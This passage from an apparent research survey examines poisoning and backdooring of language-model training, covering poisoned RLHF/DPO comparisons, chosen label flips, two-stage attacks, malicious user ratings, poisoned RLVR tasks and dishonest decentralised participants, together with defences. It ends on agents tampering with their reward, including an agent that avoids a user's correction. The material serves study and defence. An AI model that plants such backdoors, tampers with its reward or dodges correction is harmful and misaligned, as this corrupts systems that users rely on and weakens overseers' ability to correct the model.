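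Two rounds of training with 3% poisoned data include as many poisoned prompts as one round with 6%, but they produced a weaker backdoor than one round with 5%. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training. But the second round repeated the prompts from the first, so the result doesn't show what the same number of new prompts would do.

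Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in PPO and doesn't check the labels. For simplicity, they left the poisoned examples in the data for the initial fine-tuning. They state that the attack works without this, but later experiments suggest that it matters.

### How many comparisons an attacker must add

An attacker may want to change a model's behaviour in general, without a trigger. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many comparisons such an attacker would have to add to impose a target policy. They assume a log-linear policy, in which a list of features ψ describes each answer and the model gives that answer a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ). Training adjusts only the weights θ. They also assume, generously, that the attacker can invent answers with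 any features it needs.

For DPO, the minimum depends on the distance D between the target's weights and the reference model's. Training also includes a penalty, (λ/2) times the squared distance from the reference weights. When training ends, the pull of the comparisons exactly balances the penalty, which gives

λD² = Σᵢ zᵢ / (1 + e^(zᵢ)),

where zᵢ is how strongly the trained model favours the answer labelled as better in comparison i, measured as a reward difference. No term in the sum can exceed about 0.278. A comparison that the model already predicts with near certainty exerts almost no pull, and the most useful one for the attacker is one that the target policy would predict with a probability of 78%.

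With no other data and λ = 1, an attacker therefore needs at least about 360 comparisons for a target at distance 10 and about 1,440 for one at distance 20. Honest comparisons might happen to favour the target, and each could replace one of the attacker's, so the guaranteed minimum falls by one for each comparison already in the dataset. With 360 or more honest comparisons, there is no guaranteed minimum for the nearer target. Nika and colleagues also give numbers of comparisons that are always enough for the attack, and these grow in proportion to the size of the existing dataset.

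They conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to its reference model under attack than RLHF does, and that this advantage grows as the target moves further away. In the example without other data, if both methods use the same features and β = 0.1, four comparisons are enough to impose the nearer target through RLHF, compared with 360 for DPO. But this gap arises because the penalty applies to the reward model's weights in RLHF and to the policy's weights in DPO, and the reward model's weights are β times the policy's. With β above 1, DPO would need fewer comparisons than RLHF.

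The guarantee is much weaker when the dataset already contains honest comparisons. With 1,000 of them, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, D must exceed about 200 before the theorem guarantees that DPO needs more poison than RLHF. A policy with so large a D could prefer one answer to another by odds of more than e²⁰⁰ to 1. The comparison also assumes that RLHF finds the best possible policy for its reward model, but the PPO experiments suggest it often doesn't.

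### Choosing which labels to flip

Instead of adding comparisons, an attacker might reverse labels in an existing dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, found that the effect of a single reversal is simple to predict for DPO with a log-linear policy, even though this seems difficult because the effect depends on everything else the model learns.

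Suppose the model currently predicts a label with probability p. That comparison pulls the weights towards the labelled answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If the attacker flips the label, the comparison pulls the other way with a strength proportional to p. The total change is (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever p is. Flipping a label therefore always shifts the gradient of the training loss by the same vector,

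v = β (ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)),

where the gradient is the list of slopes that tells training how to adjust each weight. The vector doesn't depend on the current weights, so the attacker can calculate it before training begins.

Training stops where the gradient is zero. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the target weights. To make training stop there, the attacker must pick a set of comparisons whose vectors add up to −g. This is a subset-selection problem. For example, suppose the vectors must add up to (0.3, 0.1), and the dataset offers four:

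| Comparison | Shift from flipping its label |
|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0) |
| B | (0.1, 0.1) |
| C | (0, 0.2) |
| D | (0.1, −0.1) |

Flipping A and B works, and so does flipping A, C and D. The attacker prefers the first option because it changes fewer labels. With thousands of comparisons and hundreds of features, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. An exact solution may not exist, so the attacker may have to accept a sum that is only close to −g.

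A lower bound on the number of flips is easy to calculate. The features of each answer have length at most 1, so two answers' features differ by at most 2, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The number of flips must then be at least

‖g‖ / (2β).

If the gradient has length 5 and β = 0.1, the bound is 5/0.2, or 25 flips. An attacker who can accept a remaining gradient of length 1 needs at least 20. The bound is for a given gradient g, and changing β usually changes g as well, so halving β wouldn't necessarily double the minimum number of flips. The gradient is also a sum over all the comparisons, so a dataset ten times as large with a similar mix would have a gradient roughly ten times as long at the same target. The attacker would then need at least about 250 flips.

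Twenty-five flips would be enough only if 25 comparisons all had the largest possible effect in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues derive a stronger bound from the coherence μ, the largest overlap in direction between any two of the vectors, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. With tolerance zero and a largest shift of B, no set of up to K flips can succeed if

‖g‖² > B² (K + μK(K − 1)).

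In the example, B is 0.2. The attacker needs at least 25 flips if μ = 1, 54 if μ = 0.2, and 625 if μ = 0. A large dataset will almost certainly contain two comparisons that point in nearly the same direction, so μ will be close to 1 and the bound will be near 25.

One attack converts the problem into a search for a short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points, and suits small datasets. The other is a greedy attack that repeatedly picks the vector that best matches the direction of what remains, then subtracts it. On 50 comparisons from a dataset of Reddit users' preferences, both attacks found the same seven comparisons to flip. The lattice attack took 0.69 seconds and the greedy one about 0.0001. The attacked model's probabilities differed from those of a cleanly trained model by a total of 0.224, and the attacked model was within about 0.012 of the target.

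The researchers created each target by first flipping known labels, so they knew that a small solution existed. The tests show that the methods can recover such a solution, but not how often a target chosen for its harmfulness would have one. The fixed shift is also specific to log-linear policies, though a similar result holds for reward models that are linear in their features. In a full neural network, the effect of a flip changes as the weights change.

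### Poisoning two stages of training

Different suppliers may provide the data for each stage of training, and an attacker might poison the data from more than one of them. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), using Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. As in Rando and Tramèr's attack, the aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present.

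They first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. Replacing 2% of those refusals (90 examples) with harmful answers after the trigger gave an attack success rate above 90%. Further training on Anthropic's comparisons, with either DPO or PPO, reduced the success rate to nearly zero if the comparisons were clean.

Poisoning only the comparisons used to train the reward model also failed, even at 5%. But when 2% of the refusals and 5% of the comparisons were poisoned with the same trigger, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models. Even the combined attack failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

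A likely explanation is that PPO can only reinforce answers the model gives. If 5% of about 42,500 prompts contain the trigger, there are about 2,100 such prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries would produce about two for the poisoned reward model to reward, while a model that does so half the time would produce about 1,000. The poisoned fine-tuning data supplies the harmful answers, and the poisoned reward model keeps PPO from removing them.

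This may also explain why Rando and Tramèr succeeded with 5%, since their main experiments also poisoned both stages. Their statement that clean fine-tuning data would be enough is harder to reconcile with the newer result. One difference is that Sanderson and colleagues included thousands of explicit refusals in the fine-tuning data, which probably made harmful answers rarer at the start of PPO.

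DPO trains directly on the answers in the dataset, not on the model's own. Poisoned comparisons can therefore work without help from an earlier stage, as these results for the smallest model show.

| Poisoned share of refusals | Poisoned share of DPO comparisons | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |

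Sanderson and colleagues add the two shares together and conclude that splitting a total of 1.5% between the stages works better than using it all in DPO. But the shares are percentages of datasets of different sizes. If the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons, the split attack needed about 450 poisoned examples and the DPO-only attack about 640, so comparing the percentages understates the advantage of splitting.

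These results contradict the theoretical ranking by Nika and colleagues, at least for this kind of attack. Sanderson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which DPO was easier to poison than PPO. The theory compares DPO with perfect optimisation of a reward model, so it leaves out the main obstacle an attacker faces with PPO.

Attacks on the two stages reinforce each other mainly when they share a trigger. In a test with two independent attackers who used different triggers, the DPO attacker's trigger made Llama's answers much more harmful, while the fine-tuning attacker's trigger had a small effect. Using both triggers had about the same effect as using the DPO trigger alone. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect. Two independent attackers are thus less dangerous than one attacker with access to both datasets.

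Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates the fine-tuning backdoor without eliminating it. They cite the success of the combined attack, but the model in that attack never went through clean preference training. When they added a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, the backdoor was largely gone before PPO and didn't return. However, a backdoor planted in the DPO stage lasted through poisoned PPO.

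### Why some pretraining backdoors survive

Clean training removed these backdoors but not the unsafe command that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining. Both teams' clean training included preference data from the same Anthropic collection, so something else must explain the different results.

Clean training probably removes a backdoor more easily when the clean data opposes the planted behaviour. Anthropic's comparisons contain many harmful requests and favour safe answers to them, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes the model comply, but they have little to do with running a particular command on a computer. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence for this explanation. It planted four behaviours by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then applied clean fine-tuning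 and DPO. Writing gibberish, revealing the hidden prompt and favouring certain products or false facts all persisted measurably, but complying with harmful requests did not.

Clean training aimed at the planted behaviour also worked on Souly and colleagues' language-switching model, whether or not it had first had general training on 52,000 instructions.

The form and amount of poison also differed. Hu and colleagues planted a false fact in ordinary prose, whereas Sanderson and colleagues planted a response to imitate. Their 90 examples were far less poison than the roughly 100 million poisoned tokens in the pretraining experiments. Zhang and colleagues used sample conversations instead of stated facts and still saw three behaviours persist, so the prose format can't be the whole explanation. No experiment has yet planted the same behaviour at both stages with the same amount of poison, which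 would separate the effects of these factors.

### Votes from ordinary users

Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and companies may use the ratings in later training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can plant a false claim through these ratings, although they can't write the answers that enter the training data. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when it picks the false one. Because the attacker sees the answer before choosing the rating, this is a form of strong corruption.

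The random choice is useful because training has little to reinforce if the model almost never gives the false answer, and little left to change if it always does. In tests, two models with about 7 billion parameters gave the false answer in 68% and 47% of attempts.

For most experiments, the researchers built sets of 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious, and trained a model on them with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses individual ratings instead of pairs. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement in a normal multiple-choice question.

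| Planted content | False or unsafe option chosen before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal, random choice only | 5% | 51% |
| Made-up animal, with the target question added | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% |

In the first row, the model ended up choosing the false statement about as often as it would by guessing. That is a large increase from 5%, but it looks more like lost confidence than a firm false belief. In the other two rows, the model preferred the false statement. An attacker who could write the training examples directly would have raised the rate for the animal to 97%. The model's general ability, measured on a short test of many subjects, stayed about the same.

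As with planted documents, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. The ordinary ratings concerned other subjects, so they did little to counteract the malicious ones. This result is consistent with the lower bound on label flips, which applies to changing a policy when other comparisons about the same behaviour oppose the change.

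The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them malicious, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. After 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's programs contained a known security flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new.

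They call the effect under DPO comparable, but the reported increase on multiple-choice questions was 11%, far below the increase under KTO, and only 5% of open-ended answers were affected. They also didn't test a commercial system, which might filter ratings or combine them with other data before training.

### Defences

Developers can't just delete harmful requests from the data, because the model needs them to learn to refuse. Rando and Tramèr note that one annotator could write the prompts and another compare the answers. An honest person would then usually label the answers to an attacker's trigger prompt. Their attack also assumes that PPO includes the attacker's prompts, which would no longer be true if the reward model and PPO used different prompts. Rando and Tramèr tested neither measure, and honest labels are also noisy because annotators often disagree.

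The two-stage experiments suggest testing the finished model as well as each dataset. A developer who tested the poisoned comparisons with a clean fine-tuned model would have seen almost no effect under PPO. For user ratings, a company could limit how many each account contributes, or discard ratings of answers whose wording came from the prompt. Hillel and colleagues call in general terms for auditing and stronger safeguards but didn't test any.

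Most earlier robust versions of DPO assume that labels are wrong at random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) deals with an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Its defence uses the same fixed shift as its attack. The length of the shift vector, β‖ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)‖, is the same whether or not the attacker has flipped the label, so the developer can rank comparisons by how much damage a flip could do, without knowing which labels are false.

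Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but reduces their weight, most of all for the highest-scoring ones. Both can be combined with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The guarantees require a log-linear policy, at most K flips, and training that stays within a bounded distance of the reference weights.

For Trim-K with N comparisons, the guarantee limits how far the average gradient can be from that of clean DPO:

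error ≤ (bias from removing clean data) + Kδ / (N − K),

where δ is the highest score among the comparisons that remain. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, the attacker can flip 500, the top 500 have a score of 2, and the rest have scores of at most 0.5. Without a defence, flips could shift the average gradient by up to 500 × 2/10,000 = 0.1. After trimming, they could shift it by at most 500 × 0.5/9,500, or about 0.026.

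The bias is harder to control. Yang and colleagues prove a general limit on it, which is 0.125 in this example. That brings the total to 0.151, more than with no defence. This happens in every case because the limit on the bias already includes all the damage that flips could do without trimming. Trimming helps only if the removed comparisons have nearly the same average effect as the remaining ones. The researchers say that the theorem doesn't rank the methods.

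In their main experiment, they used 160,000 comparisons from the Reddit dataset and flipped 48,000 labels (30%) as a deliberately severe test. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a model trained with standard DPO on clean data, so lower is better. The targeted attack is the greedy one from their earlier paper.

| Method | Highest-scoring labels flipped | Targeted attack, with the extra penalty |
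|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.155 | 0.1296 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.064 | 0.1232 |
| Trim-K | 0.018 | 0.1176 |

Trim-K does well in the first column because it removes exactly the comparisons that the attacker flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes from training on 30% less data. An attacker who knew about the defence would flip labels just below the cutoff instead. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K reduced the divergence by only 9.3% compared with the penalty alone, and Soft-Trim-K reduced it by 4.9%.

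The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker flips more than K labels, but if K is set too high, the developer throws away good data. On three datasets, the versions with the penalty did better than standard DPO when 20–30% of labels were flipped. When fewer were flipped, the defence could do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues have only preliminary results for small nonlinear models. The defence addresses general label flips and hasn't been shown to stop a backdoor like the one Sanderson and colleagues created with a few hundred comparisons.

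## Poisoned tasks and dishonest participants in training on checked answers

A program can check a model's answers in mathematics and programming, so a developer may not need people to judge them. The program can compare the answer to a maths problem with a stored solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result as the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) credit RLVR with many of the recent gains in language models' reasoning.

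### Comparing answers within a group

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the standard algorithm for this kind of training. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO gives answer i, with reward rᵢ, an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

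Suppose the model gives four answers and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
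| 0 or 4 | 0 | 0 |

The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. It learns most from a rare success. For example, a single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65.

### An honest checker and 200 poisoned tasks

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their poisoning experiments because they consider it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". The model writes the answers and a fixed rule scores them, so an attacker has no human comparisons to falsify.

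That is true of comparisons, but training still needs questions and reference answers, which often come from a public dataset. Two months before that argument appeared, *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) described a backdoor planted by adding tasks to the training data without changing the checker. The added tasks made the checker reward compliance with harmful requests, so training reinforced the rare unsafe answers that even a safety-trained model gives.

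They added 200 poisoned tasks to each of three datasets: 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming problems. Poisoned tasks made up between 1.5% and 2.4% of each dataset. The table shows the results for maths. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that the model complied with at least once in eight tries.

| Model | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Maths accuracy, clean training | Maths accuracy, poisoned training |
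|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

Science and programming gave similar results, with success rates from 60.5% to 76.3%. Across all three subjects, poisoning changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points and the safety score without the trigger by at most 0.6, so a developer who ran the usual tests would not notice the poisoning.

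Guo and colleagues say that the trigger degrades safety by 73% on average, but the attack success rates they report average 69% with poisoning and 15% without, a rise of 54 points. Allowing eight tries also makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If every request were equally easy to unlock, a 69% success rate in eight tries would mean about 14% per try. The average rate per try would be higher if the successes were concentrated on certain requests.

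As with planted documents, the number of poisoned tasks mattered more than their share of the data. When Guo and colleagues kept that number constant and varied the amount of clean data, the attack worked about equally well.

Guo and colleagues also compared poisoning reinforcement learning tasks with poisoning fine-tuning examples, training the smallest Qwen model on poisoned data alone. Fifty fine-tuning examples had about the same effect as 200 poisoned tasks. But the backdoor from reinforcement learning carried over better to unfamiliar kinds of harm, such as misusing tools or writing dangerous code, where it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 39% for fine-tuning on 200 examples. It was also harder to remove. Two defences designed for backdoors reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 29% and 24% on the fine-tuned model, but only from 69% to 57% and 61% on the model trained with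 reinforcement learning. They attribute both differences to fine-tuning teaching particular responses, while reinforcement learning changes how the model decides what to do.

A small model trained to reason at length before answering was no safer. Attacks on it succeeded 84% of the time after poisoned maths training, and slightly more often when it reasoned for longer.

The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which a filter could find more easily than a short phrase. Guo and colleagues didn't test the attack against a full round of later safety training. Such training suppressed the fine-tuning backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues planted, though it may not have eliminated them.

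### Correct rewards for the wrong behaviour

This attack can teach the wrong behavior through correctly computed rewards, because the poisoned data determines what is rewarded. In the bandit and market attacks, the reward the learner observed differed from the one it had earned by an offset. Here the offset is zero in every round. An auditor who recomputed every reward would find no errors, and an algorithm designed to withstand corrupted rewards would learn the backdoor as readily as any other algorithm.

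Mistakes in reference answers can do this without an attacker. Zhu and Kang trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a working checker and reference answers that were all wrong. Its accuracy on three sets of benchmarks was 8.5–10% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training with a reward for correct formatting alone. Earlier work had reported a much smaller loss, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in its dataset were right.

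They found the same problem in a real dataset that teaches models to turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. In their maths experiments, versions of GRPO designed to cope with noisy rewards didn't make up for bad reference answers.

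Occasional random errors in the checker seem to do less harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a small October 2026 study, trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on school maths problems. The model reached 44.4% accuracy with an accurate checker, and 42.1% and 45.9% in two runs where the checker reversed 10% of its verdicts. A reward for formatting alone steered the model towards formatting instead. It formatted 97% of its answers correctly, but its accuracy rose only a third as much as with the accurate checker.

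### Correct answers that carry something else

Much of the computing time in GRPO goes into generating answers. These are short pieces of text that are easy to send over the internet, so a developer can let outsiders generate them. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers generated by a network of contributors that anyone could join.

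*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) demonstrates an attack on a related system, in which all participants share their answers and each updates its own copy of the model. A dishonest participant submits answers that pass the check but also contain unwanted content. GRPO gives each answer a single advantage and applies it to every token, so the honest participants' models learn the unwanted content along with the solution.

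In the main experiments, one of four participants was dishonest. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, and training lasted 100 updates. The researchers tried four attacks and two defences, and averaged the results over five runs.

| What the attacker adds | Effect on honest models | With a token check | With a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly 100% of answers after about 40 updates | Stopped | Stopped |
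| A false sum | In about 90% of relevant answers | Not stopped | Learned at first, unlearned after about 50 updates |
| A code library the attacker could control | In over 50% of programs | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needless length | Answers more than twice as long | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The false sum made honest models much less accurate on test questions that required that calculation. Hiding the reference answers from participants didn't prevent the phrase or length attacks, because the attacker could generate several solutions and assume that the most common answer was right.

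How participants divide the work affects how many attackers are needed. If they all answer the same questions, the attacker's answers are compared with honest ones. Suppose 3 of the 12 answers to a question are poisoned and correct. If all 9 honest answers are wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. If 6 of the honest answers are correct, the advantage falls to 0.58, and if all 9 are correct, it is zero. The attack weakens as honest models improve. It also failed when the attacker supplied a very small share of the answers.

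If each participant instead picks its own questions and supplies all the answers to them, the attacker also controls the comparison. The false-sum attack then worked almost as well with a smaller share of dishonest participants.

### Checking answers from strangers

The token check works when everyone has the same model. Each participant checks that every token in a submitted answer is among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. This catches irrelevant phrases but often misses a wrong digit in a sum, because a small model might well have made that mistake itself. *Hail to the Thief*, a blog post from Gensyn, where two of the researchers worked, reports that the check caught only about 20% of the false sums. The check can't catch the length attack at all, because the attacker generates many answers with the shared model and submits the longest correct one.

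The judge is a separate language model that reads each answer and sets that answer's reward to zero if it finds anything wrong or irrelevant. Blagoev and colleagues measured how often different judges accepted poisoned maths answers and good honest ones.

| Judge | Accepted false sums | Accepted irrelevant phrases | Accepted honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
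| 14 billion | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, verdict only | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge caught both attacks best, but it also rejected a quarter of the good answers. If a quarter of submissions contained the phrase and the rest were good, honest answers, about 1.6% of the answers it accepted would be poisoned. This judge needed to write out its criticisms before deciding. The largest judge often ignored the irrelevant phrase, perhaps because it assessed mainly the mathematics.

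Letting the trained model judge submissions itself failed completely because it learned to accept everything. It was rewarded for accepting correct answers but not for rejecting poisoned ones. A penalty for moving away from the original model gave little protection and slowed honest learning. Discarding answers with unusual rewards would also be a mistake, because early in training it would remove the few correct ones. For the length attack, the researchers suggest a limit suited to the task. They didn't test an attacker who tailors answers to fool the judge.

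Jaghouar and colleagues used stricter checks in a real training run. Contributors had to submit a compact record of the model's internal calculations, which a trusted computer could verify up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated the answer. A fixed formula assigned the questions, so contributors couldn't choose easy ones. This would also hinder the false-sum attack, which depends on picking questions where the sum comes up naturally. But an attacker who generated many genuine answers and submitted only the longest might still pass. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a later system that also verifies that answers came from the right version of the model, but this check wouldn't by itself reveal that kind of selection.

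Blagoev and colleagues point to a more complete solution for participants with identical models. If the computation is exactly reproducible and everyone knows the random seed, another participant can regenerate a submitted answer and reject the submission if the two differ.

Checking answers doesn't help if the attacker controls part of the model. Some decentralised systems split a model's layers among participants, and each runs one stage of the calculation. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), an attacker controlled a single middle stage, but not the data or the rest of the model. The attacker planted a backdoor that reduced the model's alignment score from 80% to 6% when the trigger was present. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training.

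## Agents that tamper with their own reward

The attackers described so far all wanted something from the learner, such as a promoted article, a weaker competitor or an unsafe command. But an agent that maximises the reward it observes may itself have an incentive to corrupt that reward, because altering the process that produces it can yield more reward than doing the task.

In 1954, Olds and Milner let rats stimulate a pleasure centre in their own brains by pressing a button, and the rats kept pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep. AI researchers call the equivalent in machines "wireheading". For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making a certain sequence of moves, so an agent rewarded for its score could in principle use the bug to change its score to a higher one.

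Whether an agent gains from tampering with its reward depends partly on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point per hour for cleaning, but could spend 10 hours breaking into the reward program and then collect 5 points per hour. Over 12 hours it would earn more by cleaning (12 points instead of 10), but over 100 hours it would earn more by tampering (450 points instead of 100).

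### Rewards that the agent can't check

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use a single model to describe badly designed rewards, faulty sensors and reward tampering. The model is a Markov decision process in which each state s has a corruption function Cₛ. If the true reward is r, the agent observes Cₛ(r), which equals r in states without corruption. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot always observes the maximum reward there, so Cₛ(r) = 1 for every r.

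Researchers have proved that no agent can reliably do well if every combination of true rewards and reward corruption is possible.

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward if the sensor works | True reward if the sensor reports the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking cakes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot observes the same rewards in both cases, so it can't tell them apart and must behave the same way in both. If it spends a fraction p of 100 hours in the shower, it earns 100p with a working sensor and 100(1 − p) with a reversed one. The best policy earns 100 in either case, so the robot's regret in the worse case is at least 50. In general, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any agent could have.

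An agent can do badly even when only a few states have corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues consider an environment where the agent can reach any state, can stay there indefinitely, and can find many states with high rewards. With ten states, of which at most two are corrupt, the average regret per step can still approach 0.9 out of a possible 1. This happens if one state has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0.1, and another has an observed reward of 0.1 but a true reward of 1, because an agent that maximises observed reward settles in the first state.

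An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true rewards can do just as badly. It observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check that reward against observations from other states and has no way to find out which states are corrupt.

One proposed solution is "decoupled" feedback, which tells the agent about the rewards of states other than the one it is in. The agent could watch a supervisor who knows the true rewards, read stories about what people value, or receive an occasional careful evaluation from a person. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. If q = 2, for example, at most two of the reports from five states are wrong, so the majority is right. Once the agent can learn the true rewards, its average regret falls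 to zero.

This result shows that learning is possible, but not that it is fast. For an agent that explores at random, with ten states, four actions and an average journey of at most three steps between any two states, the proof bounds the expected learning time at about 49 million steps. The proof also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, as with a faulty sensor. If the supervisor instead has the same mistaken view everywhere, all the reports give the same wrong answer.

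Another approach is to make the agent optimise less hard. In quantilisation, the agent chooses at random among the options that look good instead of always taking the one that looks best. If 100 states have high observed rewards and two of them are corrupt, it picks a corrupt one 2% of the time, while a maximiser might pick a corrupt one every time. This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

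### Tracing the incentive on a diagram

In a 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues looked for ways to remove an agent's motive to tamper with its reward. They used causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards, circles for everything else, and arrows for causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a chain does not guarantee that the incentive exists.

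Their example is a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world with a faulty reward function, which gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. The agent's natural route passes a user, who corrects the function to reward diamonds and penalise rocks. The world also contains two switches that reverse the value of rocks or of diamonds. Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the resulting positions of the objects, Θ₂ the reward function after that action, and R₂ the next reward. Two chains lead from the action to the reward:

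- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, in which the agent moves objects
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, in which the agent changes the reward function

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. A standard agent flips the diamond switch, so that both kinds of object are worth +1, then collects all three and observes a reward of 3 at every step.

The remedy is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function, Θ₁. The agent still predicts what would happen if it flipped the switch, but it scores the result with Θ₁. All three objects would then be worth 2 − 1 = 1, while the two rocks alone are worth 2, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the switch. In the diagram, R₂ now depends on S₂ and Θ₁, and Θ₁ was in place before the agent acted, so the chain through Θ₂ has disappeared.

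A longer chain can remain. After the first step, the agent will choose its next action A₂ using whatever reward function it has by then. This gives

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃,

where R₃ is still scored by Θ₁. If the user corrects the function, the agent will later collect the diamond, which the current function counts as a loss. An agent that takes this into account therefore avoids the user.

The designer can also remove this chain by making the agent plan as if it would keep using its current reward function in all later steps. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so it passes the user, receives the correction and collects the diamond. The table shows the reward per step once each agent has finished moving things.

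| Agent | Behaviour | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises future observed reward | Flips the diamond switch, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current function, anticipates later changes to it | Avoids the user and the switches, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current function, ignores later changes to it | Accepts the correction, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

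The agent in the middle row never tampers with its switches, but it scores worst on the intended reward because it protects a faulty function. Protecting the function would be useful if it were right and the main danger were accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some common algorithms may already behave in one of these ways. Q-learning may ignore later changes, while some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may anticipate them.

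The guarantee for the agent in the last row assumes that rewards depend only on the state of the world and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read the function, for instance, the agent might want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

An agent can also treat the user's corrections as evidence about an intended reward that it can't change. In the same world, it would go straight to the user to learn what to collect. But such an agent may seek more information than people wish to give, and in an extreme case might forcibly interrogate the user. The designer also has to specify how the user's behaviour reflects the intended reward, and a mistake there could make the agent ignore a valid correction.

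### Misleading a reward function that still works

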